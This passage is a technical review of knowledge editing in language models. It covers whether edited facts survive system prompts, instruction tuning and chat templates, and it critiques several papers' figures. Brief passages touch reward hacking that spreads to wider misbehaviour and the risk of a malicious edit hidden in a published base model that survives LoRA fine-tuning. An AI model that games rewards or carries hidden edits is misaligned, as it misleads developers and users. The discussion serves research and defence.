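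A model may defend a fact against argument without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts Slocum and colleagues' challenges to test a belief about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well instead of doing it). It reports that training on synthetic documents did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour.

### What the system prompt does by itself

Slocum and colleagues add a hostile instruction to the system prompt and keep the questions the same, but no operator would write that instruction. Three of their other experiments, all on document-trained models or synthetic chats, are more relevant to deployment.

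In one experiment, models trained with synthetic document finetuning had a long blog post about the method in their system prompt. Their belief in the implanted facts did not fall. So a long system prompt is not enough to bring back the old answer, at least for facts reinforced by 40,000 documents.

In another test, the system prompt restated the implanted fact. This slightly increased belief in moderately plausible facts but significantly lowered belief in the most blatantly false ones. The cause isn't known, but stating the claim explicitly may prompt the model to examine something it would otherwise accept. Repeating an edited fact in the system prompt as a precaution might therefore weaken the edit in some cases.

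The team also trained models on chats that stated the false fact, under a system prompt telling the model that the facts were false and that it had to pretend otherwise. When they removed the system prompt, the models no longer gave the false answers, so what they had learned was tied to the role. An untrained model told to pretend also answered direct questions in line with the false fact, but dropped it when told to scrutinise its reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern about role-play in facts implanted through documents, and suggests that how much a belief depends on context is mostly determined by its content. The fragility of the inverse cube law fits that view. If the same is true of edits, a believable change of employer would survive a change of system prompt better than an absurd one, whatever the editing method.

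Tests of weight edits tend to use only one system prompt. *EtCon* (2025), for instance, evaluates its edits with a single instruction to reason step by step, so the prompt's effect can't be determined from its scores. No published experiment appears to vary ordinary system prompts while keeping a simple edited fact and its question the same.

The smallest experiment that would do so needs one instruction-tuned model and about 500 facts that it already knows. The experimenter would edit each fact separately, ask the same plain question in a user turn, and change only what comes before it:

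- no system prompt;
- the model's default system prompt;
- a long prompt on an unrelated subject, such as the rules of a shop's returns desk;
- a short prompt asking the model to be careful about facts and to admit uncertainty.

For the first condition, the experimenter has to remove any system text that the template inserts. The unedited model should answer the same questions under all four prompts as a control. A judge would then sort the replies into four groups: only the new answer, only the old answer, both, or neither. Each editor requires 2,000 replies, plus 2,000 from the unedited model that all the editors can share. Because every fact appears under every prompt, a five-point loss would be distinguishable from noise even if one fact in ten changed its result between prompts.

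The unrelated prompt would show whether extra text before the subject is enough to weaken an edit. If only the request for caution brought the old answer back, the cause would more likely be how the model treats answers it is unsure of. Adding "Are you sure?" as a second user turn would test the effect of an objection without supplying the old answer, but it would double the number of replies.

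## Are instruction-tuned models harder to edit, and do edits pass from a base model to its chat version?

In the conversation tests, researchers edited most of the models after chat training. A developer can instead correct a fact in the base model and then tune the model for chat. Choosing between the two orders requires knowing how well edits work in a tuned model compared with its base model, and how much of an edit to the base model survives the tuning.

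### How much ability each kind of model loses

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They inserted CounterFact facts one after another into the same model, then measured its general ability on four benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They concluded that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly as edits accumulate. These are the MMLU scores:

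| Model | Unedited | 50 MEMIT edits | 100 MEMIT edits | 50 ROME edits | 100 ROME edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.9% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 45.2% | 46.8% | 44.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 24.6% | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 41.2% | 18.8% |

The best support for the conclusion comes from MEMIT on the Llama pair. After 100 edits, the base model had lost 4.5 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on a commonsense test, while the chat model had lost 1.8 and 0.9. On MMLU, the chat model's advantage depends on the baseline score. A single MEMIT edit raised its score from 45.2% to 47.2%. One new fact is very unlikely to cause that gain, so the unedited score may come from a different run. Measured from the score after one edit, the chat model lost 2.3 points and the base model 1.6.

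The Mistral results conflict. After 50 ROME edits, the base model had lost 24 points on MMLU and the tuned model 12, which fits the conclusion. But after 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned model scored zero on all four benchmarks, while the base model still answered some questions correctly. The ROME results for the Llama chat model don't help settle the question either, because they are nearly identical to the base model's. After one ROME edit, both models scored exactly 15.31% on GSM8K, although the chat model had started almost six points higher. Li and colleagues may have entered the base model's results twice.

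Even a clear advantage on these four benchmarks would show only less damage to the model, not better recall of the edits, because none of them tests the edited facts. An editor that changed nothing would score best. MEND left the scores of both Llama models almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, but the benchmarks can't show whether its edits were careful or had no effect.

### How well tuned models recall an edit

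He et al. measured recall only in tuned models, so neither study compares recall in a base model and its own chat version. After they used AlphaEdit to insert every ZsRE fact into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one after another, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edit prompts and 55.5% of the rewordings. ROME scored below 1% on the edit prompts in all three instruction-tuned models.

They also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. After a single edit, AlphaEdit succeeded on 43% of ZsRE edit prompts and ROME on 36%. After 100 sequential AlphaEdit edits, the rate was 46%. Those 100 edits barely changed the model's average math score, which went from 53.5% to 53.1%, so a model can keep its general ability even when more than half of its edits fail.

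He and colleagues conclude that methods which change a model's weights do worse on the reasoning model than on ordinary instruction-tuned models. For AlphaEdit on ZsRE, they cite an average over four measures of 35.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 24.2 for the reasoning model. The comparison is uneven, because the Llama model received the whole dataset and the reasoning model only 100 edits. Fewer edits should have been easier to handle, so the lower score suggests that the reasoning model is harder to edit. But on their other set of facts, the two averages were almost equal, at 16.4 and 16.3.

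Their test on news-like events is fairer because both models received one event at a time. GPT-4o split each event into triples for editing, and the questions were about the event's consequences. ROME raised the share of correct answers by 10.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.9 in the reasoning model, and AlphaEdit raised it by 7.5 and 5.2. The reasoning model gained less with both methods, but its replies could run to 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 for the instruction-tuned model. The longer replies had more room to drift from the new fact.

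The way the reasoning model abandons it can be odd. He and colleagues print three examples:

- One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model wrote "Dagobert", rejected the name in its next words and settled on Clovis I.
- Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in "Hornax". The model explained that Hornax is the Latin name of the constellation Hercules and answered "Hercules".
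- After an edit to the name of Kanye West's child, the model gave part of the new name, then decided that the question concerned a film character.

He et al. explain the first case as a return to outdated knowledge, but in the myth Eteocles' father is Oedipus. Dagobert and Clovis are both names of Frankish kings, so the edit seems to have moved the model to the wrong group of names without fixing the answer. In the Hercules example, the model did return to the old answer, but it invented an explanation to include the new word.

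Long reasoning can't be the whole problem, however. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited the same DeepSeek model with MEMIT and checked only whether the new answer was the most probable continuation. After 100 zsRE edits, success was between 28% and 31%, depending on the layers edited, compared with 25% for the unedited model. They suggest that MEMIT suits GPT models better than Llama models. That is hard to reconcile with the 90.9% that Park and colleagues got from 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although they tested the model with sentences to complete.

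Cheng and colleagues also traced where the DeepSeek model recalls facts, using a version of the noise-and-restore method behind ROME, and found the strongest effects in layers 1 to 5. Editing those layers gave the 31%, only slightly better than the 29% from editing the layers normally used for Llama2. They didn't trace the ordinary Llama model, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning training moved the facts to different layers.

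### What remains of an edit after instruction tuning

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) come closest to testing whether edits to a base model survive when it is turned into a chat model. They edited Llama3-8B one fact at a time and then tuned it on up to 100,000 examples from the Tulu 3 mixture, a public collection of instructions paired with replies. They stopped tuning when the loss on a sample of this data fell below 1.0.

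The three editors were ROME, fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. For each editor, the study compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pre-training. An edited fact counted as retained if the first meaningful word after the CounterFact prompt was the new answer.

| Facts | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
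| Edited facts still recalled after tuning | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| The model's own facts still recalled | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Every edit had worked before instruction tuning, so the tuning removed more than 60% of the ROME edits. The row for the model's own facts shows that the tuned model could still complete plain sentences, so trouble with the raw format doesn't explain the loss. With only 50 edited facts, the gap between MALMEN and one-layer fine-tuning could be partly chance, but the gap between ROME and MALMEN is too wide to be explained by chance.

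Wen and Zhang removed from the training data any text that shared key words with the edit prompts or the true answers. This makes the test cleaner but easier on the edits than real instruction tuning, where dialogues about Apple might mention its chief executive and so teach the old fact again. Their tuning was also short. The results don't directly show how edits hold up when the question is in a user turn, but an edit that the tuned model can't recall from the prompt used to make it is unlikely to do better there.

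Wen and Zhang varied the kind of tuning on GPT-2 XL. Among the editors, ROME's edits survived worst when the model trained on web text, film-review classification or instructions, but best when it trained on other facts in CounterFact's sentence format. They think ROME ties an edit to that format, so tuning in a different one disturbs it. If they are right, chat data would be a poor match for most existing edits. But the factual training set had only 3,000 examples, and they stopped training when the model reached 70% accuracy on a sample of them, so this tuning may have changed the weights less.

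### Edits under training that isn't chat

Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with up to 10,000 edits in each model. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with two methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix for each layer it adapts. DoRA is similar but trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

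None of the training data was chat. The main set had 170,000 commonsense questions, all multiple-choice except for one group of yes-or-no questions. A smaller check used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In five of the six settings compared, edits survived less well after training on HotpotQA, by up to 14 points, so training on fact-rich material may harm edits more than training on commonsense questions. Instruction data contains many factual answers, but it is also far more varied than either set.

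The table shows their success rates for CounterFact edits in the base model Llama2-7B. As is usual for this benchmark, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Edits made before tuning | Before tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 100 with MEMIT | 100.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
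| 1,000 with MEMIT | 100.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 with MEMIT | 87.0% | 70.2% | 68.3% | 48.1% |
| 100 with AlphaEdit | 100.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 48.0% |
| 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 99.1% | 52.4% | 56.9% | 48.6% |
| 10,000 with AlphaEdit | 87.4% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 48.5% |

After fine-tuning with LoRA or DoRA, MEMIT's edits mostly survive and AlphaEdit's decay badly. The difference also holds under zsRE's stricter rule. With 100 edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's score from 86.0% to 76.3% and AlphaEdit's from 93.3% to 58.0%. The unedited model scored about 46%, so MEMIT kept about three quarters of the gain from its edits and AlphaEdit about a quarter.

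Cheng and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's in the two GPT models, but the pattern is less consistent there. After 1,000 zsRE edits in GPT-2 XL, LoRA fine-tuning reduced edit success by 44% for MEMIT and 41% for AlphaEdit. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, AlphaEdit's edits survived LoRA completely. The evidence that AlphaEdit's edits decay more is therefore strongest for Llama2.

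One proposed explanation for AlphaEdit's weakness is that it confines edits to little-used directions, where changes are expected to be unstable because fine-tuning concentrates elsewhere. But the edits could just as easily be more stable there, since fine-tuning that concentrates elsewhere should leave those directions alone. Changes to the key at the end of the subject's name may matter more, because an edit that responds only to a narrow set of directions could lose more of its effect if training shifts that key.

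The last column of the table suggests a different kind of loss, in which the model forgot facts in general and not only its edits. After full fine-tuning, the model chose the new answer 45% to 49% of the time, with or without edits, about what guessing between two answers would give. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the unedited model preferred the true answer 91.4% of the time before full fine-tuning and 50.0% afterwards. Cheng and colleagues rule out general forgetting because the tuned models did well on the commonsense tasks, but the models had just been trained on those tasks. A chat model that had forgotten this much would be useless, so this column gives little evidence about ordinary instruction tuning. In GPT-J, by contrast, full fine-tuning removed only about 5% of zsRE success on average.

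The appendix's results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct would have been the most useful here because the model is instruction-tuned, but they aren't reliable. The table contains a success rate of −2.31%, and nearly all of MEMIT's scores end in .12 after LoRA and in .43 after DoRA, which independent measurements wouldn't do.

The study still matters for anyone who downloads a model because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, someone could hide a malicious edit in a published base model. If 94% of MEMIT's edits survive LoRA, adapting the model to a new task can't be relied on to remove that edit.

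### What a lost edit leaves behind

Fine-tuning an edited model usually doesn't bring back the old answer, whereas Ma and colleagues' dialogues often did. Wen and Zhang tracked an edit that changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Right after the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. Training on unrelated web text cut this to 29.7% after 0.4 epochs (passes through the data) and to 4.9% after 1.2, by which point "Intel" was the most probable word. "Microsoft" never returned to the top three. Across their 50 facts, the lost probability mostly went to words of the same kind as the answer.

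Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern. They edited a model to change Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after tuning it answered "London". Editing evidently suppresses the old answer well, and later training weakens the new answer without restoring the old one. For a deployed assistant, this is arguably worse than a return to the old answer, because a developer who checks only for that answer would miss the error.

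The Apple example also shows that a high probability doesn't make a fact durable. The new answers in that experiment started above 99% and the model's own facts at around 60%, yet the latter lasted better. Wen and Zhang suggest this is because pre-training teaches a fact through many different sentences, while ROME optimizes it for one sentence and writes it into one layer.

If an edit changes only one part of a model, later training could leave that part frozen. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers above the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edits in layer 1 survived as well as the model's own facts. Training a window of five layers around the edited one harmed the edits most. But freezing layers limits what the model can learn, and a model with edits in many layers would have few layers left to train.

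Cheng and colleagues report the opposite of Wen and Zhang. In their experiment with AlphaEdit on Llama2, 72% of 100 edits survived training of only the unedited layers, against 98% after training all layers. But the 98% appears to come from GPT-2 XL, since the appendix gives the same scores for that model and lists 61% for Llama2 after training all layers. If the 72% does come from Llama2, slightly more edits survived when the edited layers were not trained, which agrees with Wen and Zhang.

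### Moving a base-model edit into chat weights

A developer with an edited base model and a finished chat version of the original might skip the tuning and simply add the edit to the chat weights. Call the edited matrix in the base model $W_0$, the change that chat training made to it $T$, and the change that the edit made $\Delta$. The two routes give

$$W_{\text{moved}} = W_0 + T + \Delta, \qquad W_{\text{tuned after}} = W_0 + \Delta + T'.$$

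Here $T'$ is the change that chat training makes when it starts from the edited model. For a single edit, $T'$ might be close to $T$, because one small change to one matrix should hardly affect the training. If so, a moved edit would lose about as much as an edit made by the developer before tuning, and Wen and Zhang's results would be a rough guide to both.

Moving the edit to the chat model could fail because the strength of its correction, $v - W_0k$, depends on how closely the chat model's key matches the base model's. Chat training changes the layers below the edited one, so the key at "Cook" can shift even without a chat template. The correction was also sized for the base model's output, but the chat model starts from a different output, and its later layers may process the result differently.

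Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the models' internal states much further than editing did, in directions nearly perpendicular to the edit's. They see this as a reason why fine-tuning overwrites edits, but a perpendicular movement doesn't cancel the edit's contribution. That contribution could still be present but no longer be enough to produce the new answer. If so, strengthening it might bring some lost edits back.

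None of these four studies moved an edit in this way, but it happens whenever an operator edits a base model that already has several LoRA adapters. Cheng and colleagues note that many organisations keep one base model with a separate adapter for each task or client. However, Cheng and colleagues trained all their adapters after editing, so their survival rates don't apply to adapters already in use when the base model is edited.

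On this evidence, editing after tuning is the safer order. It avoids the losses that Wen and Zhang measured, and it lets the developer check the edit in the model that people will use. Editing first can also make the tuning less effective. In 122 of the 144 tuned models that Cheng and colleagues compared, the edited version did worse on the commonsense tasks than an unedited model with the same training. However, editing afterwards means that each chat version needs its own edits. A developer with dozens of adapters could run a small test of whether the versions can share edits. The developer would make the same 100 edits directly in one chat model, move them from the base model into another copy, and ask both copies the same questions in a user turn.

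## Does computing the edit in the chat format repair it?

A developer who edits the finished chat model still has to choose the text used to compute the edit. Researchers mostly use plain text, even when they plan to test the edit in a chat. Template-matched editing instead uses a question wrapped in the model's chat template, so the edited layer receives much the same input during editing as it will in use.

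### An ablation on Llama 3

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, compared edits made with and without the chat template. They studied unstructured editing, in which a model learns to answer a question with a longer text instead of a single name. Fine-tuning had done badly at this in earlier studies, and they varied four settings to find out why: which tokens count towards the loss, which layers are trained, which part of the layer is trained, and whether the chat template is used.

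The template test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited one question at a time on 975 questions from AKEW-Loc (CF), a dataset that extends earlier data built on CounterFact. Direct fine-tuning changed one matrix in the feed-forward part of a single layer. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, added small trainable matrices to the attention part of every layer.

The scores below use ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. For the edit question and its rewording, it compares the model's reply with the target text. For unrelated material, it compares the edited model's reply with the unedited model's. The overall score is the plain average of the three scores.

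| Editor | Edit question | Reworded question | Unrelated material | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 5.5 | 100.0 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, no template | 42.0 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuning, template | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 71.3 |
| AdaLoRA, no template | 95.1 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 56.3 |
| AdaLoRA, template | 100.0 | 75.2 | 36.6 | 70.6 |

An unedited model already averages 40.4 because its replies to unrelated questions are unchanged and so score perfectly on that part of the average. Fine-tuning without the template scores less than three points higher.

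That row is probably a mistake, though. The paper prints eight figures for fine-tuning without the template, four in ROUGE-L and four in BERT Score, a measure of similarity in meaning. The same figures appear in the same order in the paper's main results, as AlphaEdit's scores on a different model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and a different dataset (UnKEBench-Loc). The drop from rewording also fits that dataset better. In the main results, rewording lowers the scores of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit by at most 7 points on UnKEBench-Loc but by at least 10 on AKEW-Loc (CF), and in the suspect row it lowers the score by four. The 28-point gain that the paper calls dramatic therefore has no reliable baseline.

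The AdaLoRA rows do not show this problem. The template raised the average by 14.3 points, nearly all of it from reworded questions, which gained 42.0 points. The edit question gained 4.9 points, and unrelated material lost 4.2. The pattern is similar under BERT Score, where rewordings gained 34 points.

This gain disappeared with ten AdaLoRA edits at once. Even with the template, the score on reworded questions dropped to 26.5, below that of a single edit without the template. Fine-tuning one matrix held up much better, scoring 63.0 after ten edits and 49.2 after a hundred.

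### Was the edit mismatched, or just made on worse text?

Xiong and colleagues describe the template as a setting of the editing step, and they warn that leaving it out may create a discrepancy with the input the model expects. They don't say whether they also left it out when testing the edits made without it. The meaning of the result depends on this, and a two-by-two test shows why. An experimenter makes each edit once on the raw question and once on the same question in the chat template, then asks each edited model the question in both formats. The success rates in this table are invented to show what three different explanations would predict:

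| Edit computed on | Question asked in | Only a mismatch matters | Chat text makes better edits | The model answers better in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Raw text | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Raw text | Chat | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Chat | Raw text | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Chat | Chat | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If Xiong and colleagues tested their template-free edits on raw questions, a mismatch between the edit and test formats can't explain any gain from editing in the chat format, because both kinds of edits were tested in the format used to compute them. If they tested the template-free edits in chat, the gain could come from removing the mismatch or from better edits, and the experiment can't separate the two.

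The scores suggest that the test questions were asked without a chat template. AdaLoRA's template-free edits scored 95.1 on the edit question but 33.1 on its rewordings, a gap consistent with overfitting if the test question was exactly the text used for editing. If the test added a template, the edits stayed almost intact despite the new surrounding tokens but failed on a paraphrase, which is possible but less likely.

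With all four cells, the cost of a mismatch is easy to compute. Write $S_{rc}$ for the success rate of edits made on raw text and queried in chat, and so on for the others:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{rr} + S_{cc}) - (S_{rc} + S_{cr})\big].$$

M is 20 points under the mismatch explanation and zero under the other two.

The unedited model also has to answer in both formats as a control, because a chat template can change accuracy without any edit. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually substantially. The test used 200 mathematics questions per model, with the same worked example in both formats. Factual questions may behave differently.

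No published study appears to report all four combinations of editing format and query format. Park and colleagues queried their edits in both formats but computed none of them in chat. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* has the same gap for MEMIT-Merge. Testing all four combinations for one editor and 500 facts would take 1,000 separate edits and 2,000 replies, plus 1,000 replies from the unedited model. Asking a reworded question as well would double the replies, but AdaLoRA's gain was almost entirely on rewordings, so a test without them could miss the main effect.

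### When the subject is the first token

There is a clear experiment on one kind of mismatch. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes wrecks a model. ROME divides its update by $k^\top C^{-1}k$, where k is the key. The released code used different keys for the two k's, one averaged over random snippets and the other from the bare subject with nothing in front.

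For most subjects this makes little difference. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the disastrous edits involved a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The bare key was so different from the averaged key in these cases that the divisor was close to zero, which made the update enormous. In GPT-2 XL the divisor averaged 0.04, compared with 9.60 for ordinary subjects. The worst edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 26,085, compared with 69 before editing.

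The first token is unusual because a left-to-right model can't draw on anything before it. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, Yang and colleagues found no such difference. They repaired the code by using the averaged key throughout. This kept the models intact, but the edits then failed when the test prompt began with the subject. Putting a random snippet from the editing step in front of the test prompt brought them back:

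| Model | Success with the subject first | Success with a snippet in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 18.7% | 91.3% |

These rates cover only the cases that had caused a collapse. Llama2's cases also differ from the GPT models' in a way that hasn't been explained. Their subjects end in a full stop, and CounterFact contains only 21 of them. For the two GPT models, the comparison is half of a two-by-two test, with a snippet in place of a template. The edit is in the weights, but whether it works depends on whether the test prompt produces the kind of key used for editing. The snippet helped much less with rewordings, where success was 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J, so matching the key doesn't by itself make an edit general.

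A chat template avoids the first-token problem because a role header always precedes the user's question. A begin-of-text token is also enough. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 add one, and these models collapsed on the same kind of subject only when the token was removed. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds none, so a raw edit to a one-token subject could still have this problem. Conversely, an edit computed in Qwen's chat template might have little effect when a raw prompt opens with the subject.

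### Fitting a locate-then-edit method to the template

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need no new theory to work on chat text, but several steps involve choices that don't arise with a plain sentence. The procedure for the edit that moves Tim Cook to Amazon would be as follows.

1. Build the full input with the model's own template: the system prompt, if there is one, the user's question and an open assistant header. Convert it to tokens without letting the tokenizer add a second begin-of-text token.
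2. Find "Cook" in the user's question and record the vector that enters the edited matrix at that token. If the system prompt also mentions Cook, the code must skip that mention.
3. Repeat this with different surroundings and average the keys.
4. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the output at "Cook" until the model gives the new answer after the assistant header.
5. Choose the text from which to estimate C, solve for the new weights, and test them in the template and on raw text.

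Step 3 replaces ROME's random snippets. In ordinary ROME, a snippet goes directly before the prompt, but in a chat that would put it outside every message. The natural substitute is variation in what a deployment varies:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{K}\big(T(c_i, q)\big).$$

Here q is the question, $c_i$ is one combination of system prompt and earlier turns, T wraps them in the template, and $\mathcal{K}$ returns the vector at the subject's last token. For Llama 3.1, the $c_i$ should also vary the date that the template inserts.

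For the target text in step 4, a full sentence followed by the end-of-turn token is more natural than "Amazon" alone. After the assistant header, a chat model tends to begin "Tim Cook is", so optimizing for "Amazon" as the first word has to overcome that habit and may need a larger correction. The end-of-turn token also trains the model to stop, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that running on after the answer lowered scores more than any other factor. But the full sentence repeats "Cook". While searching for the value, the method changes the output only at the "Cook" in the question, whereas the finished weights act on both mentions. The edited model can therefore behave differently from the one that the search optimized, and only a test after the update will show whether it does.

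Step 5 asks which associations the edit should leave alone. The usual C comes from Wikipedia text, which has no role headers. Suppose that every subject's key in a user turn is the sum of a part s specific to the subject and a part t that all user turns share. The strength with which an edit to Cook reaches another subject, with key $s' + t$, then depends on

$$(s+t)^\top C^{-1}(s'+t) \approx t^\top C^{-1}t,$$

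provided that the parts for different people are unrelated to each other and to t. If ordinary text rarely uses the direction t, C is small there and its inverse is large, so the edit leaks into questions about other people asked in the same format. Including chat text in the sample would make C larger along t and reduce the leak. AlphaEdit faces the same choice, because it needs a sample of existing knowledge to decide which directions are free.

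This argument is based on the formula, and the shared part may be too small to matter. RoSE, which drops C, changed few unrelated answers. One could measure the effect by testing locality inside the template, with C computed first from plain text and then from a mixture.

### Other editors, and what the tools do

Fine-tuning is the easiest type of editing method to adapt to the chat format. The developer wraps the question in the chat template, computes the loss on the answer and the end-of-turn token, and trains as usual. Hypernetwork editors such as MEND would need new training on wrapped examples, since the hypernetwork has to learn from the gradients that chat inputs produce.

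Computing the edit in the chat format raises a further problem for editors that use the prompt's last token. GRACE stores a key from that position, and AnyEdit, a method for long texts, also edits there. In a chat template, the last token is always the end of the assistant header. This removes the mismatch that probably caused GRACE to fail when an instruction changed the prompt's ending. But the vectors at that token may now be more similar across questions, especially in early layers, where little information from the question may have reached it. GRACE could then apply one fact's correction to a question about another, so its distance threshold for a match would need to be retuned on chat inputs.

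Published descriptions of the tools don't make clear whether they use templates. Xiong and colleagues took the settings for fine-tuning and ROME mainly from EasyEdit and those for the other editors from AnyEdit's original implementation. They list layers, learning rates and step counts for ROME, MEMIT and two methods for editing long texts, UnKE and AnyEdit, but don't mention a template. If these baselines ran on questions without a template, part of fine-tuning's lead over them could come from the template. Users can check whether a tool applies one by converting the token numbers that reach the model back into text during both editing and testing.

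The template was also not the main reason for fine-tuning's earlier failures. Xiong and colleagues kept the template, layer and matrix the same in two runs, and got an average ROUGE-L of 71.3 when the loss covered the whole target and 21.6 when it covered only the final prediction token. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang (2026) likewise blames fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method on how researchers set up the training.

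### What template matching costs

An edit fitted to one template may depend on it. Wen and Zhang suspected that ROME ties a fact to the sentence format used for the edit, and a chat template is another format. The risk is greatest if every editing example has the same system prompt, because nothing discourages the method from using that prompt as a cue. The edit would then pass the developer's test but fail when an operator rewrote the system prompt. The edit also needs to work on raw text, because some software sends prompts to a chat model without a template.

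Chat templates can also differ between models tuned from the same base, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows with Mistral's own chat model and Zephyr. A developer who edits one of these models can't assume that the edit will work in the other. If a model's template changes, the developer needs to recompute the edits or at least retest them.

As a safeguard, the developer could mix formats during editing by optimizing one value across the raw question, the wrapped question and several system prompts, much as CoRE varies the preceding sentence and RoSE varies the wording. The keys are harder to combine, because an average of a raw key and a chat key may match neither well. MEMIT's formula accepts any number of keys, so the developer can enter both, with the same value for each. Using different values would bring back key collision, in which similar keys require different outputs.

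How well this works depends on how far apart the raw and chat keys are at the edited layer, which takes a few minutes to measure. If the two keys for "Cook" are nearly the same, any loss in chat must arise later, where the model writes its answer. Matching the key would then achieve little, but optimizing the value in the template could still help.

### Teaching the model to use new facts instead

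Another approach avoids computing an edit for each fact. *Learning to Edit* (2024) trained chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen to apply edits supplied in the prompt. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, extend the idea with CoT2Edit, which trains a model to reason from a supplied fact to an answer.

Their training data starts from 2,000 entries of MQuAKE, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, and about 1,000 entries that place the new fact inside a passage. A larger model writes the reasoning for each, and the team keeps only examples whose final answer is right. A similar process based on HotpotQA adds about 10,000 more. The model first learns to imitate the written reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and the expected layout. When a user asks a question, a retrieval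 system finds the most similar fact in a store of edits and adds it to the prompt.

These are the success rates on CounterFact for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model:

| Editor | Edited fact | Reworded | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 90.4% | 74.3% | 52.2% |
| LTE (*Learning to Edit*) | 91.4% | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 92.4% | 81.8% | 67.9% |
| CoT2Edit | 93.6% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

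CoT2Edit's advantage is small on the edited facts and large on the other two measures. Its performance comes mostly from training, since the same system without it scored only 55.1% on edited facts. However, the training also harms performance on unrelated facts. On ZsRE, CoT2Edit scored 73.1% on these, while IKE and two other methods that answer with the original weights scored 100%. The CoT2Edit paper also reports exactly zero for every locate-then-edit method on facts stated in passages. This is probably because the team considered those methods inapplicable, since Xiong and colleagues ran ROME on that kind of data and got partial matches with the target.

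A stored fact is plain text, so changing the template doesn't require recomputing it. For ten edits to Llama 3, Fu and colleagues list editing times of 183 to 211 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and zero for CoT2Edit. The table gives no unit, but if these are total times in seconds, recomputing 1,000 edits after a template change would take five to six hours with any of the first three methods.

The edit still depends on format, because the model learned to reason in one particular layout. An operator's system prompt that asks for a short answer with no explanation would conflict with that training, and the paper's main experiments vary neither the system prompt nor the template. Retrieval can also fail in conversation. If a user asks about Tim Cook and then writes "Who employs him?", the second question doesn't contain the name that the system needs to find the right fact. The software could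 add the name to the question before searching. The model may also abandon the edit when the user objects. IKE, which also supplies the fact in the prompt, almost never kept the new answer after an objection. Testing CoT2Edit with the same objections would show whether training a model to reason from a supplied fact also makes it keep the new answer.
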